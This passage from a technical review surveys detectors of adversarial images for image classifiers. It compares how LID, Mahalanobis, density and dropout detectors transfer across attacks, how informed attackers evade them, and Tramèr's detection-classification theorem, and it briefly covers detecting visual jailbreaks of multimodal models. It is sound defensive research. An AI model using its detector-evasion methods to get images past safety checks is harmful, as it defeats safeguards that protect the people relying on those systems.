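Ma and colleagues ran this kind of test on CIFAR-10. They trained each detector only on images from the single-step fast gradient attack, the simplest of their five, and tested it on all five. These are the AUCs:

| Score | Fast gradient (seen) | BIM, stopped | BIM, 50 steps | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 64.92% | 69.15% | 89.71% | 85.72% | 91.22% |
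| Dropout uncertainty | 70.53% | 81.67% | 2.65% | 86.79% | 91.27% |
| LID | 82.38% | 82.30% | 91.61% | 89.93% | 93.32% |

The uncertainty detector's AUC on the 50-step BIM attack fell from 97.32% to 2.65% when Ma and colleagues trained it on fast gradient images instead of on that attack, because the regression gave the score the wrong sign. LID's AUC fell much less with the same change, by about 8 points on the 50-step BIM attack, about 6 on each of JSMA and C&W, and almost nothing on the shorter BIM attack.

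LID also scored higher on three of the attacks it wasn't trained on than on the one it was, because those three are easier to detect. Measuring transfer requires comparing LID's score on each attack with the score it gets when trained on that attack, and by this measure it lost accuracy.

Retraining a regression on a single score can only preserve or reverse the ranking of the inputs, so it cannot explain why kernel density's AUC on the 50-step BIM attack fell from 98.70% to 89.71%. The cause may be the way Ma and colleagues rescaled the test data.

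The other attacks weren't entirely unseen, either. Ma and colleagues had used them when choosing k for LID and the bandwidth for kernel density, and they don't mention choosing new values for this test. This probably affects LID less than kernel density, which is more sensitive to its setting.

Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner and larger test. They used the same FGSM images to train the regression and tune the other settings, so the other attacks influenced neither step. They tested three unseen attacks (BIM, DeepFool and C&W) on each combination of two networks and three datasets, which gives 18 comparisons with a detector trained on the attack being tested.

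| Score | Average loss of AUC | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 3.1 points | 95.73% to 72.20% (DeepFool, SVHN, ResNet) |
| LID | 11.2 points | 96.89% to 55.82% (BIM, CIFAR-100, ResNet) |
| Kernel density with top softmax value | 15.5 points | 96.80% to 3.10% (BIM, CIFAR-10, DenseNet) |

Mahalanobis distance clearly transferred best. It lost less than two points on BIM in every case, which isn't surprising, because BIM is so similar to FGSM. On C&W it also usually lost less than two points, and on one network it gained slightly. It lost more on DeepFool, where its AUC on the ResNet fell by 13.5 points for CIFAR-10 and 23.5 for SVHN. DeepFool images only just cross the decision boundary, while the FGSM images in these tests were heavily altered, so layer weights that suit one attack may not suit the other.

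Lee and colleagues concluded that their detector, trained on FGSM, "can accurately detect much more complex attacks". The claim is fair for BIM and most of the C&W results, but 72.20% on DeepFool is well short of accurate. They also wrote that LID can generalise well, which is hard to reconcile with its AUC of 55.82% on BIM, an attack closely related to the one it was trained on.

### Other networks, datasets and kinds of data

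The loss also depended on the network. For detecting DeepFool on SVHN, training the Mahalanobis detector on FGSM rather than on DeepFool itself lowered AUC by 1.6 points on a DenseNet and 23.5 on a ResNet. Good transfer on one network is therefore weak evidence of good transfer on another, even with the same dataset and attacks.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a detector tuned on adversarial images could reject images unlike the network's training data. They proposed this as a way to tune the detector without examples of such images. They tuned it on FGSM images and tested it on photographs of house numbers, with a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, it rejected 89.6% of the house numbers, compared with 90.8% when they tuned it on such photographs. The rate fell from 96.4% to 75.8% for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and from 91.9% to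 41.9% for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Tuning on FGSM images worked well in many of their 18 combinations of network and datasets, but not in these two ResNet cases.

In all these tests, Lee and colleagues refitted the class means and regression weights for each network and dataset. This measures whether a method works when refitted, which is an easier test than fitting a detector on one network or dataset and using it unchanged on another. Lu, Chen and Yu came closer to the harder test by making adversarial images on a different network, and LID did badly on them.

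There is less evidence from other kinds of data. Chen and Wu found the same reversed ranking in brain recordings as in images when they trained on one attack and tested on another. For malware, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, list a statistical test that Grosse and colleagues used on MNIST digits, the DREBIN set of Android apps and genetic data, and count its use across domains as an advantage. But using the test on both malware and digits doesn't show that a detector fitted to one would work on the other.

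### Learning the feature instead of choosing it

If badly chosen features were the only problem, a network that learned its own features from the activations should avoid it. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) built such a detector in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*. It is a small network that branches off the classifier at one layer, takes that layer's activations as input, and returns the probability that the image is adversarial. They froze the classifier's weights, used one attack to make an altered copy of every training image, and trained the detector to tell the copies from the originals.

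The CIFAR-10 classifier was a 32-layer ResNet that classified 91.3% of clean images correctly. The detector was tested on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would score 50%. When the training and test attacks were the same, the detector scored above 80% against every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% against those that reduced it below 10%. The perturbations were small. The L-infinity versions of FGSM and BIM changed each pixel value by at most 4 on a 0-to-255 scale.

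Detectors transferred unevenly between attacks. Those trained on BIM also worked on FGSM images and worked fairly well on DeepFool images. Detectors trained on FGSM did badly on BIM images, and those trained on DeepFool did badly on the other attacks.

Metzen and colleagues repeated the test with another standard network, VGG16, on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They used L2 and L-infinity versions of both BIM and DeepFool. Each row of the table shows how accurately a detector trained on one attack detected each of the five.

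| Trained on | FGSM | BIM, L-infinity | BIM, L2 | DeepFool, L2 | DeepFool, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| BIM, L-infinity | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% | 83% |
| BIM, L2 | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| DeepFool, L2 | 84% | 81% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepFool, L-infinity | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

The FGSM detector fell from 89% on its own attack to 61% on the L2 version of DeepFool. The detector trained on the L2 version of BIM did no better than 61% on the L-infinity version of the same algorithm, though on CIFAR-10 detectors had transferred well between the two norms. By contrast, the detector trained on the L-infinity version of DeepFool scored at least 81% on everything and matched the FGSM detector on FGSM images. (The test set had only 500 photographs, so differences of a point or two mean little.)

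DeepFool was a poor training attack on CIFAR-10 but the best one on ImageNet. This may be partly because the detector's position varied by attack only on CIFAR-10. There, Metzen and colleagues attached the detector at a middle layer for FGSM and BIM and at a later one for DeepFool, because those positions worked best for those attacks. On ImageNet they used the same layer for every attack. Choosing a layer to suit an attack tunes the detector to that attack, so learning the feature instead of handcrafting it didn't remove the dependence on the attacks used in design.

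Learning the detector from data still required labelled examples. It replaced the researcher's hypothesis about what an adversarial image looks like with patterns learned from a single attack. Metzen and colleagues thought that transfer depends mainly on whether different attacks choose among the many possible perturbations in a consistent way. A detector trained on one attack can find another that exploits the same regularities, but its training doesn't teach it to recognise an attack that exploits different ones. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that the method detected 99% of FGSM and JSMA images, but found it much weaker against their own attack.

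Metzen and colleagues found that, on ImageNet, detectors usually transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. This helps a designer choose which attack to train on, but the designer can't know whether an attack that nobody has invented yet will be similar to the ones in the training set.

### When only the strength changes

A detector can fail even when the attacker keeps the same algorithm and changes one setting, such as the perturbation size. Metzen and colleagues found that detectors trained on large perturbations did badly on small ones from the same attack, while detectors trained on small perturbations worked reasonably well on large ones. Wiyatno and colleagues describe a similar finding for a separate network trained to recognise FGSM and BIM images. It couldn't detect images made with a perturbation size different from the one used in training,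 especially a smaller one.

This suggests training on the smallest perturbations that still fool the classifier, but Metzen and colleagues found a case where that failed. On ImageNet, a detector trained on BIM images with an L2 budget of 400 (on the 0-to-255 pixel scale) stayed at chance. A detector trained on the same attack with a budget of 1,200 recognised the smaller perturbations with 78% accuracy, so they did contain a pattern that a detector could use.

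The confidence κ is the most important setting for C&W. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018), Lu, Chen and Yu trained a LID detector on C&W images made with the same κ as the test images. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 still fell from 99.05% at κ = 0 to 82.87% at κ = 40, and the share of attacks it caught fell from 89.17% to 40.38%. Narrow training data can't explain this drop, because the training examples matched the test. Much of the drop probably comes from the feature itself, since high-confidence images seem to have a LID closer to that of clean images.

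### What handcrafted features still offer

A detector built on handcrafted features needs much less data than a learned detector. Feinman and colleagues' regression fits only three numbers, while the detector that Metzen and colleagues trained for ImageNet has about 2.3 million weights. A handcrafted detector is also easier to inspect. Anyone who reads the formula s = 1.5u − 1.0d can predict which attacks will get through, but finding such a weakness by looking at 2.3 million weights would be much harder.

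Some detectors built on measurements of this kind have also transferred well. Fidel and colleagues use SHAP, a method that divides a network's output among its units according to how much each contributed. They apply it to the 64 units in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Each unit has one contribution for each of the 10 classes, which gives 640 numbers, and a small neural network learns to recognise adversarial images from them.

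Fidel and colleagues trained their detector on many attacks with varied settings, leaving out one combination of algorithm and norm at a time, and tested it on that combination. The AUC was 0.965 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on MNIST, almost the same as the 0.966 and 0.967 they got with every attack in the training set. This result is more encouraging than those of Ma and colleagues or Lee and colleagues, but the test was easier because the training set could still include the same algorithm with another norm, and close relatives, such as BIM when they held out PGD. The result supports training on a wide range of attacks, but it doesn't show what happens with an attack unlike any of them. Fidel and colleagues left attacks on the detector itself, and transfer between classifiers, to future work.

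The most recent strong claim for handcrafted features comes from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*. Their detector ignores the classifier completely and computes 51 numbers from the image:

- Nine describe its frequencies, such as how much of the picture's energy is in fine detail.
- 39 describe its gradients, meaning here how brightness changes from pixel to pixel. A histogram of their directions supplies 36 of these.
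- Two describe edges and texture.
- One measures how far the image is from a reference set of normal images.

A small classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters then classifies each input as clean or adversarial. Yang and colleagues tried a support vector machine, a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They used FGSM, PGD, C&W and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images based on ImageNet, with 6,000 images for each attack, half of them clean. Accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85% when the training and test attacks were the same, and between 86.17% and 99.6% when they were different.

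These transfer results are very good for a detector trained on a single attack. For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran a detector related to SafetyNet that clusters ReLU activation patterns. Its accuracy fell from about 98% on familiar attacks to about 85% on unfamiliar ones. They name XGBoost as their best classifier, and it has the highest AUC, but in their table the support vector machine had higher average accuracy on unfamiliar attacks, about 97% against XGBoost's 95%.

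The lowest accuracy, 86.17%, came from the small neural network when Yang and colleagues trained it on C&W and tested it on DAmageNet. Its AUC was still 99.19%, so it ranked nearly all the adversarial images above the clean ones, but its threshold was wrong for the new attack. Setting the threshold using only clean images would probably have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Yang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, which is much weaker than their experiments. One theorem shows that an attack moves an image's features by at least as much as it changes two of them, fine-detail energy and gradient entropy. That is true of any feature list that includes those two, and it doesn't rule out an attack that leaves both unchanged. Another theorem shows that a straight boundary can separate a clean image from its altered copy, but this is true of any two different points, and a detector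 needs one boundary that works for all images.

Yang and colleagues describe the normal half of their data only as clean images, whereas Feinman and colleagues and Ma and colleagues also included noisy images. Several of the most important FeatureLens features measure frequencies, which ordinary camera noise or file compression can also change. Without noisy images in the test, it isn't clear how many false alarms such changes would cause.

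Yang and colleagues also tested visual jailbreaks, which are images altered so that a model that reads both pictures and text will comply with harmful requests. Accuracy was 86.82% at an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and rose to 98.20% with no limit on the change. Even 16/255 is twice the 8/255 budget common in tests on CIFAR-10, so the result is weak evidence about jailbreaks that alter the picture less.

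In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (March 2026) set out to handle both known and unseen attacks on systems that label every pixel of a scene, but they offer little evidence on either. They report results only for FGSM, and those results measure the damage to the labelling. The overlap between predicted and true regions falls from 1.00 to 0.10 as the perturbation budget rises to 0.10. They give no detection rate for an unseen attack. Their detector is also hard to interpret, because they built it by copying the weights for the first two classes of a 102-class classifier without explaining why those classes should correspond to clean and adversarial images.

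Neither study tests its detector against an informed attacker. Sharawy and colleagues mention that adaptive attacks defeat many detectors but don't try one on their own detector. The attacks in the FeatureLens experiments all target some other model, and none is designed to keep the 51 features within their normal range.

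## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

If a detector uses a fixed score formula and threshold, an attacker who knows them can compute the score of any image before submitting it. The attacker can then adjust the pixels a little at a time, within the allowed perturbation size, until the classifier is wrong and the score is low enough for the detector to accept the image.

An attacker can adjust 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and has to meet only two conditions, fooling the classifier and getting past the detector. If the detector's threshold rejects 5% of clean images, the attacker's image only has to score as less suspicious than those 5%. The detector can stop the attacker completely only if it rejects every image within the budget that fools the classifier. If it misses some, the protection depends on how hard those images are to find, and a researcher who tests with a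 weak attack may wrongly conclude that there are none.

### Ten detectors and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner ran the first broad test of this kind in 2017. They considered an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows it, and an intermediate one who has to build a copy of it. They used the L2 version of their attack, always targeting a chosen wrong class. The classifiers were a convolutional network with 99.4% accuracy on MNIST and a ResNet with 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

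The tests with an informed attacker measured how often the attack succeeded and how much it had to change the image. A detector that doesn't stop the attacker may still force larger and perhaps visible changes. Without a detector, the average L2 distance between the original and altered images on MNIST was 2.05.

| Detector | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra "adversarial" class | 98.5% caught on MNIST | 100% success, MNIST distance 2.26 |
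| Separate network that inspects the pixels | 98% caught on MNIST | 100% success, MNIST distance 2.31 |
| Metzen and colleagues' network on inner layers | 81% caught at 28% false positives on CIFAR-10 | evaded, CIFAR-10 distance up 34% |
| Principal components of the pixels | works on MNIST, no signal on CIFAR-10 | evaded |
| Classifier restricted to the main components | not tested | easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
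| Principal components of the inner layers | 62% caught at 37% false positives on MNIST (first stage) | no separate test |
| Statistical test on whole sets of images | no signal in 100 MNIST or 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | no separate test |
| Kernel density | works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | evaded on MNIST, distance 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | 75% caught on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, MNIST distance 3.68 |
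| Blurring the image before classifying it | 80% of barely misclassified images corrected | evaded with no extra distance |

Carlini and Wagner judged six of the ten detectors much less effective against the unaware attacker than their designers had believed. Metzen and colleagues' detector had caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images, but it caught only 81% of Carlini-Wagner images while also rejecting 28% of clean ones. Carlini and Wagner found this detector very hard to train and reported their best version, so a better-trained one might do somewhat better. The informed attacker evaded it by changing CIFAR-10 images by an average distance of 0.227 instead of 0.169, and a person still could not see the difference.

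Keeping the detector's parameters secret helped little. To simulate the third attacker, Carlini and Wagner split the training data evenly between defender and attacker, and let the attacker develop the attack on his own copy of the model. Images built on this copy fooled the retrained classifier with the extra class 98% of the time at an average distance of 5.3, compared with 98% at 5.1 for an undefended network. Against Metzen and colleagues' detector, 84% of the images evaded the version the attacker had never seen. Raising the attack's confidence brought that to 98% but increased the distortion by 28%.

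### A detector that had learned the border of MNIST

Principal component analysis describes an image by the directions in which the training images vary, ordered from most to least variable. Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that adversarial images have unusual weight in the least variable directions. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this on MNIST and looked for the cause.

MNIST digits sit in the middle of a black square, so the border pixels are nearly always zero. The last 74 of the 784 principal components, which account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, consist mostly of these pixels. Typical attacks change every pixel slightly, including those in the border, so the detector was in effect checking whether the border was still black. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images on that dataset.

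The signal came from the dataset and from how existing attacks changed images, so an attacker could remove it and still get the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner did this by leaving the later principal components unchanged. Based on several such cases, they warned that detection results on MNIST may not hold on other datasets. Of the ten detectors they tested, they rated kernel density the most effective on MNIST, but it was useless on CIFAR-10.

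### Why two good studies disagree about density

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner compared each test image's kernel density with that of its nearest adversarial version, made by an attacker who didn't know that a density score existed. The adversarial image had the higher density 80% of the time, so the detector would usually have rated it as safer than the original.

Feinman and colleagues had found almost the opposite. In their CIFAR-10 test, density fell for 92.4% of Carlini-Wagner images.

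Both results can be correct, because the experiments differed in several ways. Feinman and colleagues used the L0 version of the attack, which changes few pixels, while Carlini and Wagner used the L2 version, which spreads a small change over the image. Feinman and colleagues also attacked a simpler convolutional network, while Carlini and Wagner attacked a more accurate ResNet.

Later results suggest that the network mattered a good deal. Against the L2 attack, kernel density had an AUC of 91.35% on Ma and colleagues' small convolutional network but only 55.93% on Lee and colleagues' ResNet, even when combined with the top softmax value. The experiments differed in other ways too, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but the change of norm alone can't explain the disagreement.

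On MNIST, where density did work, the informed attacker had to move images by 3.81 instead of 2.05, far enough for people to start noticing. The third attacker evaded the detector at the same distance, using a density estimate built from 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used.

Carlini and Wagner attacked the density score and the dropout score separately, not the regression that Feinman and colleagues used to combine them. To evade the regression, an attacker would have to satisfy both scores at once, which may take more distortion, but probably not much more. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) cites earlier work by He and colleagues, which found that a group of defences is usually little stronger than its best member.

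### What dropout achieved

Dropout uncertainty did best of the ten defences and is the only one that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. It caught 95% of CIFAR-10 images made with the Carlini-Wagner attack when the attacker was unaware of the detector, which agrees with Feinman and colleagues' results.

The detector still caught 60% of the images from even their first informed attack. They found that this attack was badly matched to the detector's score and designed another, which succeeded 98% of the time. Had they stopped after the first attack, the defence would have seemed fairly strong.

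The second attack needed larger changes, raising the average distortion on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, to 1.1. The attacker can't know which units dropout will switch off on the next pass, so he needs an image that fools nearly every version of the network. This is much like fooling a network he has never seen, which on CIFAR-10 takes about four times the usual distortion even without a detector. Dropout therefore removed most of the advantage of knowing the network's weights. Carlini and Wagner considered this a success and called randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

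However, the altered CIFAR-10 images still looked identical to the originals. A distance of 1.1 is also less than the 1.74 that the common 8/255 budget allows, which may partly explain why dropout uncertainty failed in later tests by Feng and colleagues. On MNIST, attacking a copy trained on other data again worked nearly as well as attacking the original. Images made using the copy fooled the defended network 90% of the time, or 98% with 15% more distortion.

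### Later tests of SafetyNet and local intrinsic dimensionality

Neither SafetyNet's scores nor LID's give an attacker a useful gradient. Each detector's designers tried an attack that used knowledge of the detector, and it mostly failed. Later researchers evaded both detectors with attackers who knew less.

In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) tested SafetyNet against an attacker who had no access to its parameters. The attacker could submit images and see the classifier's logits and the detector's output, but didn't know which layer the detector used. The attacker trained substitutes for both networks on these outputs and used the substitutes' gradients to create adversarial images. These images fooled the classifier and passed the detector in 98 of 100 cases, at an average L2 distance of 3.37. They also passed SafetyNet's additional rule for rejecting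 images near a class boundary.

Hashemi and colleagues built their own version of SafetyNet because Lu and colleagues hadn't published their code. They tested it only on MNIST, an easier dataset than those in the original experiments. The original detector on a larger network might be harder to defeat, though Carlini and Wagner's results give little reason to expect a detector to do better on harder images than on MNIST.

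The same study has results that favour SafetyNet. An attacker who saw only the predicted labels never succeeded at any of four budgets. An attacker who made images on four other networks and relied on them transferring succeeded at most 17% of the time, with distortions above 5.5. Hiding the logits and the detector's score would therefore have made a large difference against these particular attacks.

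LID failed against an attacker with even less information about the detector. Ma and colleagues had tried an attack that used knowledge of LID, and it never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues traced this to a flaw in the attack. An image's nearest neighbours change as the attack alters the image, so following the gradient for the current neighbours doesn't lead to a low score. They instead made high-confidence adversarial images without using any knowledge of LID. Within an L-infinity limit of 0.015, just under 4/255, these images cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%. LID accepted 97% of them as clean, compared with 98% of the real clean images.

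This result is evidence against the idea that all adversarial inputs have a high LID, a doubt that Athalye and colleagues raised themselves. It doesn't refute a security claim, because Ma and colleagues had said that they did not intend LID as a defence.

Training on high-confidence adversarial images doesn't fix the LID detector. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu trained it on five confidence levels together, with five times as many adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 it then detected only 44.58% of the lowest-confidence images, compared with 89.17% when they trained it on those alone, and at most about 44% at any other level. They also generated high-confidence adversarial MNIST digits on a different network. The target network classified only 5% of these correctly, and LID detected 36%, although its training examples came from the same attack at the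 same confidence.

### Four newer detectors and a better attack

By 2021, more researchers were testing against informed attackers, and several newer detectors had passed their designers' tests. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, suspected that these tests were weak. An attack that must fool both the classifier and the detector can focus entirely on one of them, for example by making an image look extremely normal to the detector while the classifier still labels it correctly. The attack then fails, which makes the detector look stronger than it is.

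Bryniarski and colleagues designed an attack that avoids this waste and tried it on four published detectors, with full knowledge of each. They measured the share of attempts that produced a randomly chosen wrong label and escaped detection, with the detection threshold set to reject 5% of clean images. The L-infinity budget below is 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. The earlier figures come from the original papers or are upper limits based on them.

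| What the detector uses | Dataset | Earlier attack success | Success of the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted weak spots that leave a known activation pattern | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% |
| Activations in the fully connected layers (DLA) | CIFAR-10 | at most 13% | 83% |
| Disagreement with a second classifier that sees a transformed image | CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 93% |
| Statistics of differences between neighbouring pixels | ImageNet | 3% | 99% |

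At 8/255, the attack succeeded every time on all four detectors. Against Sperl and colleagues' DLA, it still succeeded 86.5% of the time even with a threshold that rejected half of all clean images. The detector with planted weak spots failed completely against this informed attack, despite an AUC of 99.4% on images from FGSM, a simple attack.

The neighbouring-pixel detector is the closest of the four to a purely handcrafted method. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced its final classifier with a small neural network, so they showed that an attacker can control the features, but not that an attacker can beat the exact original system. Their result is a reason to be cautious about FeatureLens, whose features also describe patterns in the pixels.

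### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

All these results concern particular detectors, so they don't rule out that a future one will work. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that any robust detector can be used to build a robust classifier for perturbations half as large.

Let f be a classifier with a detector attached, so that f(x) is either a label or a rejection. Call f robust on a clean image x with true label y, at distance ε, if two things hold:

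- f gives x itself the label y.
- For every altered image within ε of x, f either gives the label y or rejects the image.

The first condition excludes a detector that rejects everything. Now build a classifier g that never rejects. Given an image x̂, which someone may have altered, g works as follows:

1. If f accepts x̂, return f's label.
2. If f rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and return the label f gives to that image.

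Suppose f is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker moves x to some x̂ no more than ε/2 away. If f accepts x̂, its label is right, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If f rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts x. The search may find a different image x′ instead, but the triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from x:

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

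So f's label for x′ is also correct, and g classifies x̂ correctly. The argument works for any distance metric and for each image separately, so g is robust at ε/2 on at least as large a share of images as f is at ε. For example, a detector robust at 8/255 on 90% of images gives a classifier robust at 4/255 on at least 90%.

Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. It can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearer valid message.

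Anyone could write down the classifier g, but nobody could run it, because it has to search for an accepted image. Up to 9^3,072 images (about 10^2,931) lie within 4/255 of a CIFAR-10 image, and for a neural network there is no known efficient way to find an accepted one.

Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. This again requires an impractical search. The detector's accuracy on clean images drops to the classifier's robust accuracy, because it also rejects correctly classified clean images that are this close to a differently labelled one.

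### Checking a detection claim

The theorem gives a three-step way to judge a detector's published results without attacking it. Robust classifiers have been scrutinized for years and have public records, such as those in the RobustBench benchmark, but detectors have no comparable baseline.

First, turn the detector's results into a single robust accuracy. The detector fails on an image if it rejects the clean version, misses the altered one, or if the classifier was wrong to begin with. Adding the three rates gives a cautious lower bound:

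$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - (\text{false-positive rate} + \text{false-negative rate} + \text{clean error})$$

The next step is to compare the detector's figure with that of the best robust classifier for the same norm and dataset, at half the detector's perturbation budget. If the detector's figure is far higher, its designers have either unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification or overestimated their detector.

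Tramèr's example is a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, tested against an informed attacker with an L2 budget of 4. The detector missed at most 19% of attacks with a false positive rate of 20%, and the classifier's clean error was 5%. These figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 100 − (19 + 20 + 5) = 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached only 10% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2, so he concluded that the informed attack had probably been too weak.

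He applied the check to 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. The table lists that detector, three methods from earlier sections, and a statistical test by Roth and colleagues, which is one of the two exceptions.

| Detector | Budget claimed | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID, MNIST | L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
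| Density with dropout uncertainty, CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Raghuram and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

The right-hand column reflects classifiers from 2021 or earlier, so checking a newer detector requires newer records. A better record makes a given claim less suspicious. This check doesn't work for a paper that reports only an AUC, because the bound requires the false-positive and false-negative rates at the same threshold.

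### What the theorem leaves open

A failed check doesn't prove that a detector is broken. The classifier g is too slow to run in practice, and slow classifiers might be far more robust than fast ones. Tramèr concedes that nobody knows, but he thinks it unlikely. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images but much less on new ones, which suggests that robust classifiers lack data rather than computing power, and building g requires no additional data. Anyone who believes that unlimited computation at test time would greatly improve robustness can reasonably give the check less weight.

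The theorem also applies only to detectors that withstand every perturbation within the budget. It doesn't limit how well a detector can catch a particular attack, or an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, so dropout's 95% on CIFAR-10 in Carlini and Wagner's test is consistent with it. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case. That is fair when a paper claims security, but less so for LID, which Ma and colleagues had not proposed as a defence.

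Detection can still be useful under the theorem. A detector may withstand perturbations twice as large as a classifier can at the same accuracy, which is a real gain if the owner can tolerate the rejections. Defences with mathematical guarantees come very close to this ratio. Tramèr compared a classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255 to a detector with a guaranteed 37% at 8/255. When the budgets were doubled to 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector, the figures were 33% and 32%.

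The theorem doesn't cover some attacks, such as adversarial patches, because its proof requires a measure of attack size that obeys the triangle inequality. A patch, like a sticker on a road sign, can change a small connected area by any amount. Its size is usually measured by that area, which doesn't obey the inequality.

Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector works. It shows only that the claim is no more ambitious than existing results on classification, and the detector may still fail against a well-designed attack.

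### What a credible test reports

Carlini and Wagner, Athalye and colleagues, and Bryniarski and colleagues all give advice on testing, and most of it answers a mistake that they had found in a published evaluation. At a minimum, a paper that proposes a detector should report the following:

1. What the attacker knows and how far he may change the input. Athalye and colleagues would let him know at least the architecture and the training algorithm, and submit queries. They see no point in limiting his computing time, since a defence that only makes attacks slower is no more robust.
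2. Results on strong iterative attacks at several strengths, including high-confidence ones. FGSM and JSMA are acceptable as a first test but not as the only one. If one attack evades the detector on 40 of 100 images and another on 40 different ones, the detector has failed on 80, so the paper should count the best attack for each image instead of averaging over attacks.
3. Results against an informed attacker whose attack someone designed after the detector was final. The paper should also show that the attack itself works. With no limit on distortion, it should succeed almost every time, and if it doesn't, the attack is probably stuck. Lu and colleagues' L2 attack on SafetyNet usually failed to change the label at all, which should have been a warning.
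4. True-positive rates at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. Carlini and Wagner ask for the first, and many papers already use the second. An AUC or an overall accuracy can accompany these figures but can't replace them.
5. Results on more than one dataset and more than one norm. At least one dataset should be harder than MNIST, where a detector can do well by checking that the border is black.

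## Detectors that depend less on chosen features or known attacks

Most detectors in those tests relied on a formula that a researcher had chosen, on examples of known attacks, or on both. Later designers have tried to remove one or the other. Some use random noise instead of attacks to train a network's uncertainty. Others model what clean images look like, or train a detector against attacks aimed at that detector. All these methods still rely on some assumption about what an attack does to an image, and few of their designers have tested them against an attacker who knows about the detector.

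### Uncertainty trained on noise

Feng and colleagues' re-evaluation of Bayesian networks left out detectors that attach a Bayesian component to an existing network. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2021) built one in *LiBRe*. They replace the last block of layers in an ordinary trained network, such as a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, with 20 copies of that block. The earlier layers keep a single set of weights. They then train the network for a few more passes through the data, sending each image to one randomly chosen copy, which lets the copies' weights diverge.

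When a new image arrives, the network runs once through the earlier layers and then through all T = 20 copies. Copy t returns a vector of hidden features, z_t, and the detector measures how far these vectors spread around their mean z̄:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert z_t \rVert^2 - T\,\lVert \bar{z} \rVert^2\right]$$

This is the dropout variance from earlier, computed on hidden features instead of softmax probabilities and with a divisor of T − 1 instead of T. With two copies, it equals half the squared distance between their feature vectors.

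The extra training also teaches the copies to disagree about altered images. Deng and colleagues add uniform random noise to each training image, send the result through two of the copies, a and b, and reward the network for

$$R = \min\left(\lVert z_a - z_b \rVert^2,\ \gamma\right)$$

The cap γ limits how far training pushes the copies apart. They set it to 0.5 on ImageNet after seeing that clean images usually scored below that.

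Deng and colleagues justify the noise by saying it covers every kind of adversarial example. Uniform noise can in principle produce any perturbation within its range, but it almost never produces an adversarial one. So the network has to generalise from noise to attacks it has never seen, and only experiments can show whether it does.

On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 16/255, the detector's AUC was between 98.3% and 100% on ten attacks, and the classifier's accuracy stayed at 76.2%. LID's AUC fell to 76.2% on its worst attack, even though a separate LID detector was trained on each attack. Deng and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. In the table, DIM is an iterative attack that randomly transforms the image at each step, and the simpler network fits one bell curve to each weight in the last layers instead of using 20 copies.

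| Version | FGSM | C&W | PGD | DIM |
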